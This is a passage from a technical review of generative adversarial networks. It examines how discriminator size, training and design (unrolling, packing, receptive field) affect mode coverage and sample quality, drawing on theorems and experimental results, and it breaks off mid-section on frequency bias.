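A network with many parameters can still detect little. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani and colleagues trained critics to their optimum on several toy datasets, using real data with added Gaussian noise of variance 1 in place of a trained generator's output. Some critics used weight clipping, the original Wasserstein GAN's method for bounding the critic's slope. These critics learned very simple functions and failed to capture the higher moments of the data. Critics trained with a gradient penalty followed the structure of the data.

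Adding this noise to the two-cluster data would more than double each cluster's standard deviation, from 0.5 to 1.12, but a linear critic could not detect the change because the mean would stay at 0. Gulrajani and colleagues observed that clipped networks ended up with extremely simple functions when training pushed them toward their steepest possible slope. In their experiment, clipping pushed most weights to one end of the permitted range or the other. Other limits on the weights, including weight decay, caused similar problems.

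Gulrajani and colleagues do not claim that critics always fail this way in practice. Their fixed generator covered every mode, so the experiment shows that the critics failed to detect blurred detail, but it doesn't test whether they would detect missing modes. It also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to what it detects, since the same architecture did much better with a gradient penalty.

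Large discriminators may also behave like simple ones early in training. Li and Dou tracked the moments of generated and real MNIST digits and found that GANs match low-degree moments early on. *Forward Super-Resolution* (2021) reports the same pattern within 6 × 6 pixel patches, where the moments began to match after epoch 10. This agrees with networks' tendency to fit coarse structure before fine detail. If a strong discriminator detects mainly coarse differences at first, adding a separate weak one helps less.

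### Why limited capacity cannot enforce diversity

Arora and colleagues' main result applies to any discriminator whose output changes at a limited rate as its parameters change. Suppose it has n parameters, and let L be that limit. Take m samples from each of two distributions. If

m ≥ c · n · log(Ln/ε) / ε²

for some constant c, then with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−n), the neural net distance between the two sets of samples is within ε of the distance between the full distributions. The number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and does not depend directly on the dimension of the data.

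The proof replaces the infinite set of discriminators with a finite one:

1. Choose a grid of parameter settings so fine that every discriminator is within ε/(8L) of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to n.
2. For one fixed discriminator, the average score over m samples is close to the true average. The probability of an error above ε/4 falls exponentially with ε²m.
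3. Add up these probabilities over the whole grid. The total is tiny once m reaches the size in the theorem, so the error is at most ε/4 at every grid point at once.
4. Any other discriminator differs from its nearest grid point by at most ε/8 at every input. This changes its true average and its sample average by at most ε/8 each, so its total error is at most ε/2.

The two distributions each contribute an error of up to ε/2, so the total error is at most ε. For example, suppose a discriminator has 1,000 parameters, each rounded to one of 100 values. There are then 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible discriminators, but 4 million samples are enough to estimate all of their average scores to within 0.025, because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators.

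The theorem is useful for training because success on a finite sample carries over to the full distribution, as measured by neural net distance. But the same argument applies to a generator that stores m real images and outputs one of them at random each time, so its neural net distance from the full data distribution is also at most ε. A discriminator with n parameters therefore cannot reliably distinguish the data from a generator with only about n/ε² different outputs, up to constants and logarithms.

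More training data do not help. A larger training set gives a more accurate estimate of each discriminator's average score over the full data distribution, but that average is already almost the same as the average over the generator's list of images. The generator does not have to memorise training images. Its images can be fresh draws from the data distribution, so a search for copies of training images would not reveal the problem. Every image is real, so sample quality is perfect and only diversity suffers.

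How much diversity is lost depends on the number of modes. If the data have M equally common modes, a generator that can produce only m randomly chosen images misses a fraction of about exp(−m/M). With 4 million images, it would almost certainly cover all of 1,000 modes, but it would miss 99.6% of a billion. Arora and colleagues have data with very many modes in mind, since the number of modes can grow exponentially with the dimension.

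The theorem therefore has little bearing on the benchmarks in this debate. The smallest discriminator that Doan and colleagues used on Stacked-MNIST had about 540,000 weights. With ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 54 million, and a generator that produced only that many random real images would cover all 1,000 modes. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why some GANs covered only a few hundred. Weak discriminators could still be the reason, because generators with far fewer outputs may also go undetected, as the one with three values did. Arora and a co-author later tested trained GANs for limited diversity by searching for near-duplicates among their samples.

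### Why not use an unlimited discriminator?

Unrestricted distances detect every missing mode in theory, but they can be badly wrong when calculated from samples. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each direction, so a typical point lies about 1 from the centre. In high dimensions, two independent draws are almost always about 1.4 apart. Two sets of samples from this distribution therefore have no close pairs unless the sets are exponentially large. Their Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, the maximum, although the true value of both is zero.

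A perfect generator would therefore appear far from the data. One that had memorised the training examples would appear almost perfect, because its samples would match the training set, even though its true Wasserstein distance from the data distribution would be more than 1.

Adding a little noise doesn't solve this problem. Arora and colleagues prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of samples stays within 1/m of its maximum unless the noise is quite large compared with the spread of the data. Blurring helped in the two-cluster example, but that calculation used exact densities in one dimension, so the benefit does not carry over directly to a finite set of images.

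Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. A set of discriminators must be large enough to identify the data distribution and small enough to avoid fitting the sample. They bound the second risk for a generator distribution q_m trained on m real examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

d_F(p, q_m) − min over q of d_F(p, q) ≤ 2R_m(F) + 2Δ·√(2 log(1/δ)/m) + ε

The left side is the gap between the trained generator and the best one available. Δ is the largest absolute score, and ε is the error left by imperfect optimisation. R_m(F), the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the functions in F can fit random labels of +1 and −1 on m examples. A larger set of discriminators can fit random labels better, which loosens the bound. The generator's size does not appear in the bound.

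The result is partly circular, because F also defines the distance on the left, and a smaller set of discriminators makes the test easier. For single ReLU neurons, the error in neural net distance falls in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as much data halves it. When Zhang and colleagues convert this into the bounded Lipschitz distance, the error falls only as m^(−1/(d+3)). In 100 dimensions, halving it would take about 10³¹ times as much data. Training directly on the bounded Lipschitz distance gives a similar rate, so the slowdown comes mostly from the stricter measure rather than the weakness of the neuron.

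Newer theory suggests that a large discriminator does not always increase this error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures a GAN's error with a benchmark set of functions that is separate from the discriminator set. The part of the error that comes from having few real examples depends on the complexity of the discriminator set or the benchmark set, whichever gives the smaller value. If the benchmark functions are simple, this part can stay small even with a very large discriminator. Another part, which comes from sampling the generator, depends on the generator and discriminator sets together.

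### Matching the discriminator to the generator

The trade-off assumes that the discriminator must cope with every possible generator. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, observe that it only has to detect the faults that its own generator can have. They say that a set of discriminators F has restricted approximability for a set of generators if, for every generator distribution q in that set,

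γ_L(W(p, q)) ≲ d_F(p, q) ≲ γ_U(W(p, q))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, γ_L and γ_U are increasing functions that equal zero at zero, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". By the left-hand inequality, a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, which rules out substantial mode dropping. If F is also small enough to generalise, a moderate number of samples is enough.

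Even a linear critic can meet this condition. Suppose that, in the two-cluster example, the generator reproduces each cluster correctly and can change only their proportions. If it gives the left cluster a share w, its mean differs from the data mean by 6·|w − ½|, which is also the Wasserstein distance. The linear critic that could not distinguish a generator stuck at 0 from the data can now detect any missing or underrepresented mode, so whether a discriminator is too weak depends on what the generator can produce.

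Bai and colleagues' main theorem covers invertible generators, networks in which every output comes from exactly one noise vector. The noise has as many dimensions as the data, and every layer can be reversed. In this case, a discriminator with at most two more layers than the generator can represent the function log p − log q for any two distributions the generator can produce. The difference between this function's averages is

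E_p[log p − log q] − E_q[log p − log q] = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

Like the pair of discriminators in D2GAN, this single one therefore penalises both missing modes and unrealistic samples. Bai and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

W(p, q)² ≲ KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ≤ d_F(p, q)

They also show that the sampling error is at most about √(d⁴ log m / (δ⁴m)), where δ is a lower bound on the standard deviation of each noise input. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension, even though such a generator can have exponentially many modes. If training makes the neural net distance small, most of those modes must appear.

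Polynomial growth can still be far too fast in practice. For a 64 × 64 colour image, d⁴ is about 2 × 10¹⁶, so with constants ignored the bound would require more images than any dataset contains. The theorem also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Bai and colleagues think an invertible network probably cannot do this for real images, which seem to lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. They extend the approach to generators with fewer noise inputs than outputs by adding an adjustable amount of noise to both distributions, but the bounds are weaker.

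In two small experiments, the researchers trained Wasserstein GANs on points from a circle and from a spiral in the plane. The generator and discriminator were ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, not the special designs from the theorems. At intervals, they trained a new discriminator from scratch to measure the neural net distance. This distance rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance, and the generator ended up very close to the data. A discriminator with fewer than 3,000 parameters was therefore strong enough here, although each dataset formed one continuous curve with no separate modes to drop.

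Bai and colleagues conjecture that real GANs lack diversity because training fails to minimise the neural net distance, not because the distance cannot detect the lack of diversity. In support, they note that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's samples from real data. In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, for example, a new discriminator trained against a finished DCGAN reached perfect accuracy. Doan and colleagues' ring experiment also fits the conjecture, because the single discriminator's gradients were steep around modes that the generator never recovered.

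### Differences that no practical discriminator detects

The conjecture cannot hold for every generator. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) construct small generators of fixed depth whose output is far from the data in Wasserstein distance, but which no ReLU discriminator can detect if its size, depth and slope grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The discriminator's average scores on real and generated samples differ by less than one divided by any polynomial in the dimension.

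The construction uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography, which stretch a short string of random bits into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. If each 200-bit string is a mode, a generator given 100 random bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings, less than one in 10³⁰. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to continuous noise and data. They rely on the standard but unproven assumption that there are pseudorandom generators whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits. In an experiment with one candidate generator, a neural network trained by standard methods could not distinguish the generator's output from uniform random data.

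Exponentially large discriminators would detect the difference, but nobody could train them. The result means that increasing capacity within practical limits cannot guarantee coverage for every generator, so Bai and colleagues need restrictions on the generator, such as invertibility. It doesn't show that ordinary training on images would produce such a generator.

### Equilibrium and training

GAN training aims for an equilibrium, in which neither network can improve its result by changing alone. Arora and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium exists under mild conditions for any data distribution. If a generator architecture can concentrate its output near any single point, then a mixture of about n/ε² such generators, up to logarithmic factors, can match the data so well that no discriminator with n parameters gains more than ε over guessing. The discriminator's best response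 is then to output a value close to one half everywhere. A single generator with roughly n²/ε² parameters can imitate the mixture by using part of its noise to choose among the components.

Each component may produce little more than one image. A discriminator output of one half is therefore weak evidence of mode coverage, because the discriminator can give that output both for a perfect generator and for one that repeats a long list of images.

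The proof led Arora and colleagues to train mixtures. On CIFAR-10, they combined five generators with five discriminators of the same architecture and measured the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and they are spread over many classes. The mixture scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair with five times as many parameters. More capacity alone gave only part of the gain, but the researchers changed the generator as well as the discriminator and did not count modes.

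The existence of an equilibrium does not mean that training will find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the updates are

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the players slowly spiral away from it. With η = 0.1, they are about 64% further away after 100 steps.

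Most of the statistical theory does not address this problem. *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) notes that bounds on how accurately samples estimate a neural net distance ignore the errors from optimising the generator. Other work includes the generator but commonly assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective on the sample.

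In practice, a generator can fail to match even the low-degree moments of the data. Li and Dou trained the same GAN on MNIST with identical settings but different random seeds. In one run the generator matched these moments, while in another it got stuck and never did.

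## What happens to coverage when only the discriminator is strengthened?

Doan and colleagues changed the number of discriminators and the weighting of their feedback along with capacity. Other researchers have kept the generator's architecture fixed and strengthened a single discriminator by enlarging it, training it closer to its optimum or giving it several samples at once. Coverage usually rose or showed no clear change. The main exception was an uneven result on faces.

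### Size, where modes can be counted

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) showed the clearest effect of discriminator size in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained one small generator on Stacked-MNIST against discriminators of two sizes. The smaller discriminator's layers had a quarter as many channels as the matching generator layers, and the larger one's had half as many. With ordinary training, the generator covered 31 of the 1,000 modes (standard error 21) against the smaller discriminator and 628 (standard error 141) against the larger one. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with 50 runs per size and five times as much training, and counted 79 and 488 modes.

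Both discriminators were much smaller than "quarter" and "half" suggest. Their layers add up to about 590 and 1,890 parameters, while the generator has roughly 290,000. The smallest discriminator that Doan and colleagues used on this dataset had 540,000 weights. The experiment therefore shows that coverage collapses with an extremely weak discriminator, but it didn't test the range of sizes in the acGAN mixes.

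A large discriminator does not guarantee coverage either. Metz and colleagues report that GANs of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes with ordinary training, and the discriminator in their example model has about 370,000 weights. A DCGAN trained by Lin and colleagues covered only 79 modes with a discriminator of 4.3 million parameters. The generators also differed, and the DCGAN's generator was updated twice for each discriminator update.

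On the grid of 25 clusters, Lin and colleagues varied the width of the discriminator's hidden layers from 50 to 250 units. This changed the parameter count by an order of magnitude, but they found no significant effect on the number of modes or on sample quality. They averaged ten runs per setting and warn that the standard errors were large. Even the narrowest discriminator had three hidden layers for data with two coordinates, so perhaps none of the discriminators was weak for this task.

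### Counting distinct faces

Portraits have no list of modes to count. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, instead estimated how many different images a generator can produce. Their test uses the birthday paradox: among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator picks uniformly from N images, the probability of a duplicate among s samples is about

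1 − exp(−s²/(2N))

This reaches one half when s is about 1.18·√N, so a batch size that produces duplicates half of the time suggests that N is on the order of s². The test has three steps, which the experimenter repeats over many batches:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.

When a DCGAN trained on CelebA generated batches of about 400 faces, at least half of the batches contained a duplicate. This suggests that the model could generate at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs.

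Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with eight discriminator widths, from 16 to 128 channels in the first layer, and left all other settings unchanged. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the largest discriminator was about 64 times the size of the smallest. Estimated diversity grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. Arora and Zhang suggest that adding capacity beyond that point may require more depth, and they call the experiment a "crude first test".

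The trend fits the theorem that a discriminator with n parameters cannot enforce much more than n/ε² distinct outputs. But the theorem does not explain the numbers, because a DCGAN discriminator of the usual width has about 4.3 million parameters, which puts the theoretical limit far above 160,000 images.

The test can also underestimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. It estimates 1/ΣP(x)², where P(x) is the probability of image x, and a few very common images can dominate this sum. If one face has a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 contains it at least twice about 61% of the time, however many other faces the generator can produce. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration would be a failure of training. They also treat their estimates as upper bounds, since a better similarity measure could only find more duplicates.

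Poor images make the test unreliable. On LSUN-Bedrooms, a shared noise pattern corrupted about 5% of the output, and the most similar pairs came from these samples. This is a problem when comparing discriminators, because their size can change image quality as well as diversity. The test also doesn't compare the samples with the data's modes. In the two-cluster example, a generator that covers only the left cluster would pass because it produces an unlimited number of distinct points.

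Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CelebA with batches of 1,024 images. The last column applies the formula above to their duplicate rates.

| Width of first layer | Discriminator parameters (millions) | Probability of a duplicate | Implied number of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.27 | 1.00 | Too few to estimate |
| 32 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 960,000 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 0.86 | 270,000 |
| 80 | 6.7 | 0.65 | 500,000 |

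The weakest discriminator gave the least diversity, as in the earlier test, but the second weakest gave the most. With 20 repetitions, sampling error is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.42 to 0.86, although differences between training runs might. So diversity on faces may not grow steadily with discriminator size.

### Depth, with the slope held fixed

*Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian, 2021) limited the slope of every critic to 1, whatever its depth, which removed a weak discriminator's supposed advantage of being smoother than a strong one.

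Their theory predicts opposing effects. With W for the Wasserstein distance and d_F for the neural net distance as before, let p_m be a sample of m real examples. If training finds the generator with the smallest neural net distance from the sample, its Wasserstein distance from the data exceeds the best achievable one by at most

2T + 2·d_F(p, p_m), where T = max over q of [W(p, q) − d_F(p, q)]

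T is the largest difference from the data that the critics fail to measure, over all distributions q that the generator can produce. Enlarging the critic reduces T, while enlarging the generator can increase it, because the generator's output can then differ from the data in new ways that the critics don't detect. The second term is the error from using a finite sample, and it can grow as the critic gets larger.

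Biau and colleagues trained generators and critics with two, three, five or seven layers on mixtures of one, four and nine Gaussian clusters in the plane. All hidden layers had 20 units, so the critics ranged from 81 to 2,181 parameters. Recall, averaged over five random seeds, rose with the critic's depth and fell with the generator's. The Wasserstein distance from the data shrank with deeper critics and grew with deeper generators. The pattern was the same with unlimited real data and with only 5,000 examples, which suggests that the differences shallow critics missed did more harm than overfitting.

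When all critics had the same bound on their slope, the ones with more layers did better, which is direct evidence against the idea that low capacity itself helps coverage. The result doesn't show whether a small discriminator would do better than a large one if neither had a bounded slope.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, deep generators paired with shallow critics again did worst. On these datasets, the researchers measured only the Wasserstein distance between image features, which doesn't separate coverage from quality.

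### Faults that the generator's own discriminator misses

Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied what goes wrong when the discriminator is small. They used the same DCGAN generator throughout and varied the number of channels in the discriminator's layers from 8 to 256, with spectral normalisation to bound the discriminator's slope. They trained each GAN for 500,000 steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CelebA.

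Each generator was evaluated using discriminators that had never supplied it with gradients. An auxiliary discriminator started from different random weights and was trained alongside the original on the same task. An independent discriminator was trained from scratch after the generator was finished. If either detects a larger difference between real and generated images than the original does, the original is underfitting, meaning it has failed to learn a difference that a discriminator could have detected.

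With few channels, the generator reduced the difference measured by the original discriminator to zero, but not the one measured by the auxiliary discriminator. Both discriminators had the same architecture, so the original could have represented that remaining difference. Adlam and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from how capacity interacts with optimisation. The theory of neural net distance does not account for this problem because it assumes that training finds the best discriminator in the set.

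As the number of channels grew, the auxiliary and independent discriminators generally measured smaller differences between real and generated samples, so the generators were improving. The result was similar when these discriminators kept a standard 64 channels, so the improvement did not come only from changing them. FID agreed fairly well with the independent discriminator on CIFAR-10. Neither measure shows how much of the improvement was in coverage.

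### Training the discriminator closer to its optimum

*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2017) separates the effect of training from that of capacity in a very small model. The data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The generator is a mixture of the same form that learns only its two means. The discriminator outputs 1 on two intervals and 0 elsewhere, so its only parameters are the intervals' four endpoints.

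These four parameters are enough to measure exactly how far any such generator is from the data in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. So if training fails, the reason cannot be a lack of capacity.

For each pair of starting means on a grid, Li and colleagues ran training 120 times with random starting intervals. When they set the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update, the generator always came close to the data unless its two means started equal. When the discriminator took only one ordinary gradient step per update, the generator often failed to do so.

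Part of the explanation is a failure called discriminator collapse. If one of the discriminator's intervals lies where generated samples are denser than real ones, each gradient step shrinks it until it has zero width. It then contributes nothing to the generator's gradient and can never widen again. Extra discriminator steps don't help, because they shrink the interval further instead of moving it to a better place. A discriminator can lose effective capacity this way during training, even though its parameter count stays the same.

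Because the modes here overlap heavily, this result does not necessarily contradict Arjovsky and Bottou's warning about optimal discriminators. Li and colleagues prove that the optimal discriminator works in general for this model, but note that the starting gradient can be as small as about exp(−C²) when the means lie up to C from zero. In the two-cluster example, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the centres lie at −6 and 6, so the starting gradient could be as small as about exp(−36), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

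The model also calculates the generator's gradient exactly, by integrating over each entire Gaussian. Ordinary GAN training relies on the discriminator's slope at individual samples, which is almost always zero when the discriminator outputs only 0 or 1. The optimal discriminator's success therefore doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

### Simulating the discriminator's response

Finding the optimal discriminator before every update is too expensive for neural networks, so Metz and colleagues approximate it. Before each generator update, their unrolled GAN simulates K steps of discriminator training from the current parameters θ_D:

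θ_D^(k+1) = θ_D^(k) + η · ∂V/∂θ_D^(k)

The generator then minimises V against the simulated discriminator θ_D^(K). Its gradient with respect to its own parameters θ_G has two terms:

∂V/∂θ_G + (∂V/∂θ_D^(K)) · (dθ_D^(K)/dθ_G)

The first term is the usual gradient, computed with a better-trained discriminator. The second term accounts for how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. If the generator concentrates on one mode, the discriminator will soon lower its scores there, and this term penalizes the generator before that happens. The actual discriminator takes only one ordinary step at a time.

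On a ring of eight clusters, an ordinary GAN covered only one cluster at a time, moving from one to the next. With ten simulated discriminator steps, the generator spread over the whole ring. Three simulated steps were enough with or without the second term, so the better-trained discriminator accounted for the improvement. The second term mattered when the generator took five updates for each discriminator update. Training then needed five simulated steps with the term and ten without it.

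On Stacked-MNIST, unrolling the discriminator for ten steps raised coverage from 31 to 327 modes with the quarter-size discriminator and from 628 to 817 with the half-size one. Metz and colleagues believe that unrolling "effectively increases the capacity of the discriminator", which would explain why the smaller one gained more. Strictly speaking, capacity stays the same, because training doesn't change which functions a network can represent. But unrolling lets the generator learn from functions that the discriminator could represent but had not yet reached. Adlam and colleagues later measured this shortfall.

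In Li and colleagues' two-Gaussian model, the method reached the optimum more often with five simulated steps than ordinary training did, but it still failed from many starting points.

### Judging several samples together

Lin and colleagues strengthened the discriminator by showing it m samples at once, either all real or all generated, and having it give the group one score. This method, called packing, enlarges only the input layer. A group of images can show a lack of variety that the discriminator could not detect from a single realistic image.

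A calculation shows why packing penalises missing modes in particular. Suppose the data have ten equally common modes. One generator misses two of them and produces the other eight equally often. Another covers all ten, but produces five of them 6% of the time each and the other five 14% of the time each.

| Samples per group | Total variation, two modes missing | Total variation, unequal proportions |
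|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A discriminator that scores single samples can distinguish either generator from the data equally well, whether the generator misses modes or produces them in unequal proportions. A discriminator that scores groups of four samples can detect the missing modes much more easily than the unequal proportions. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

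The proof concerns what the discriminator can detect, not the gradient it gives. For independent samples, the log-odds of an optimal packed discriminator are the sum of the log-odds of the individual samples:

log-odds(x₁, …, x_m) = log(p(x₁)/q(x₁)) + … + log(p(x_m)/q(x_m))

The slope with respect to any one sample is therefore the same as without packing, about 10⁻³⁰ at the covered centre in the two-cluster example. Groups of four raise the non-saturating loss's multiplier from 0.67 to 0.94, which makes no practical difference. If packing helps a generator cover distant modes, it must do so because the discriminators are not optimal or because it keeps the generator from dropping those modes.

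In experiments, having the discriminator judge samples in groups increased mode coverage. On the ring of eight clusters, pairs raised coverage from 6.3 modes to 7.9. On the grid of 25, groups of four raised it from 17.3 to 24.8, while the share of good samples fell from 94.8% to 93.6%. On Stacked-MNIST, the DCGAN that had covered 79 modes covered all 1,000 in each of ten runs with groups of two, three or four. Groups of four added only 0.3% to the discriminator's parameters.

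The very small discriminators allow a comparison between packing, unrolling and size. The table gives the average number of Stacked-MNIST modes covered.

| Training | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Metz and colleagues | 31 | 628 |
| Ten simulated steps, Metz and colleagues | 327 | 817 |
| Ordinary, Lin and colleagues | 79 | 488 |
| Groups of two, Lin and colleagues | 485 | 841 |
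| Groups of four, Lin and colleagues | 667 | 820 |

Feeding images to the quarter-size discriminator in pairs raised coverage as much as doubling its channels did. Pairing added 54 weights, while doubling the channels more than tripled the parameter count. With the half-size discriminator, larger groups of images brought no further gain.

Packing also made duplicate faces rarer at every discriminator size in the CelebA test. With the smallest discriminator, the probability of a duplicate fell from 1.00 to 0.33, and image quality improved.

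Other ways of comparing samples are less dependable. Minibatch discrimination adds a layer that compares the images in a batch. In the DCGAN experiment, it enlarged the discriminator to 48 million parameters, but the generator covered only about 25 modes, fewer than with the plain discriminator. With the very small networks it did much better, reaching 264 and 837 modes. Lin and colleagues suspect the method is very sensitive to the training setup.

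### Recent image models

Two papers by Hyun, Lee and Heo also find gains from larger discriminators, but they report FID rather than a separate measure of coverage. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) enlarged the generator and the discriminator separately on ImageNet, and FID improved notably more with the larger discriminator. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) includes an ablation that kept the generator fixed and replaced the base discriminator with a medium-sized one. FID after 12 epochs fell from 5.11 to 4.28.

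Some of this gain may come from better coverage. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) fitted FID against precision and recall separately. FID correlated more strongly with recall on varied datasets such as ImageNet, and more strongly with precision on portraits. But a correlation across models cannot establish what changed in one ablation.

The later model also shows that a larger generator does not always need a larger discriminator. Its best version, with an FID of 1.56, has a generator with 960 million parameters and a base discriminator with 96 million. But Biau and colleagues found that on their toy data, deeper generators did worse unless the critic was deeper too.

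The earlier of the two papers reports that, at a fixed learning rate, a wider network's output changes more at each step, in proportion to its number of channels. This complicates every comparison of sizes. Training at the larger sizes often diverged until the researchers reduced the learning rate in the same proportion. Arora and Zhang left the other settings alone when they widened the discriminator, so by this rule their widest one trained up to eight times as fast as their narrowest. Their result may therefore partly reflect faster training.

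### Why the results differ from the claim for weak discriminators

The results disagree partly because the discriminators differed in size. Coverage fell most sharply with discriminators of a few hundred parameters, and Doan and colleagues used none that small for images. Coverage might collapse when the discriminator is below some minimum size and depend mostly on other factors above it.

The generator's starting point may also matter. In the ring experiment that best supports Doan and colleagues, the generator had already settled on two clusters when the other six appeared. Most of the experiments here started with an untrained generator, so they tested whether a discriminator could prevent mode dropping, not whether it could reverse it. The two-Gaussian model suggests that this difference is important. When the generator's two means started equal, they received identical gradients and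 stayed together even with an optimal discriminator. However, the generator's symmetry caused that failure, and a weak discriminator would not have fixed it.

The experiments also differed in regularisation. Biau et al. and Adlam et al. bounded the slope of every discriminator, so their large ones could not become as steep as the single discriminator in the ring experiment. Large discriminators may help coverage when their slope is bounded and harm it when it is not. The Stacked-MNIST comparisons are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because the larger discriminator did better there without a bounded slope.

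On photographs, changing the loss can have a larger effect than any of the changes in discriminator size. In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, replacing the WGAN-GP objective in an otherwise matched setup raised recall on LSUN-Bedrooms from 0.098 to 0.450 and precision from 0.388 to 0.598. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the objective, since the new one also changes the strength of the gradient penalty relative to the rest of the loss.

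Faulty measures are a less likely explanation. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that recall wrongly rose from 0.086 to 0.308 as the researchers removed 80% of the generated medical images, mode by mode, because the balls around the remaining samples widened. The coverage metric fell, as it should. Biau and colleagues avoided this error by always comparing 4,096 samples, and their Wasserstein distances agreed with recall. The Stacked-MNIST results do not use recall. *CADMA* points out that a single recall score cannot show whether a generator has dropped modes completely or only produces too few samples from them.

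None of these experiments isolates the effect that Doan and colleagues describe. To isolate it, researchers would have to take a generator that has already dropped known modes and train copies of it against single discriminators of different sizes, adjusting the learning rate for each size. They would run each size with and without a bound on the discriminator's slope, and count how many of the missing modes return.

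## How does a strong discriminator improve sample quality, and when does it stop?

A discriminator can improve a sample only in respects that affect its score. Suppose it begins by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels, with brightness a and b, and computes its score f from the average. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂a = ∂f/∂b = ½ · f′((a + b)/2)

If a discriminator uses only the average of two neighboring pixels, both pixels receive the same gradient. The discriminator can then make the pair brighter or darker but cannot change the contrast between them. If the generator blurs edges at this scale, no gradient corrects the blur, and adding layers after the averaging doesn't help. Sample quality therefore depends on both the discriminator's capacity and which image details affect its score.

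### Receptive field

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports experiments on what happens when a discriminator cannot detect larger structures. The system it describes, pix2pix, turns one kind of image into another, such as a map of labelled regions (road, car, building) into a street photograph. Its discriminator scores square patches separately and averages the results. The researchers varied the patch size. They measured quality by giving the generated photographs to a network that labels the contents of real ones, then counting the pixels it labelled correctly.

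| Patch size in pixels | Pixels labelled correctly | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 42% | Blurry, greyish |
| 1 × 1 | 39% | More colourful, no sharper |
| 16 × 16 | 65% | Sharp, with a tiling pattern |
| 70 × 70 | 66% | Sharp, less tiling |
| 286 × 286 (whole image) | 42% | Similar to 70 × 70 |
| Real photographs | 80% | – |

A one-pixel discriminator can compare colours but not edges. Training with one changed a generated bus from grey to red but did not make the image sharper. Training with 16-pixel patches produced sharp images, but they had a repeating pattern too large to fit in a single patch. Using 70-pixel patches reduced that pattern.

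When the discriminator scored the whole image instead of patches, accuracy fell to the level reached with no discriminator, even though this network received all the information that the patch discriminators did. The paper suggests that it was harder to train because it was deeper and had many more parameters. The experiments changed the patch size by changing the number of layers, so receptive field and capacity varied together.

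Pix2pix also relies less on its discriminator than a GAN that starts from noise. The label map sets the layout, and a second loss penalises pixel differences from the real photograph. A GAN that generates portraits from noise has neither, so only the discriminator can correct the arrangement of a face.

The same paper tested a discriminator that did not receive the label map, and so could not penalize a realistic photograph of the wrong street. Without the pixel loss, the generator then produced nearly the same photograph for every map, and accuracy was 22%, compared with 57% when the discriminator received both the map and the photograph. Giving the discriminator the map therefore improved variety here as well as realism.

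*Face Transfer with Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) reports that a discriminator with a small receptive field gave more diverse faces, because only the individual patches had to be realistic, but that too small a receptive field gave deformed faces. This suggests a trade-off like the one Doan and colleagues describe. Some of the diversity may have come from deformed faces, since a generator can produce many more arrangements of facial features than real people have.

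### Fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carrying edges and texture. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested whether discriminators have particular trouble with high frequencies. They removed the generator so that its limits wouldn't affect the result. Instead, they adjusted the pixels of ten artificial images directly, using the gradient of a discriminator trained on ten real ones.

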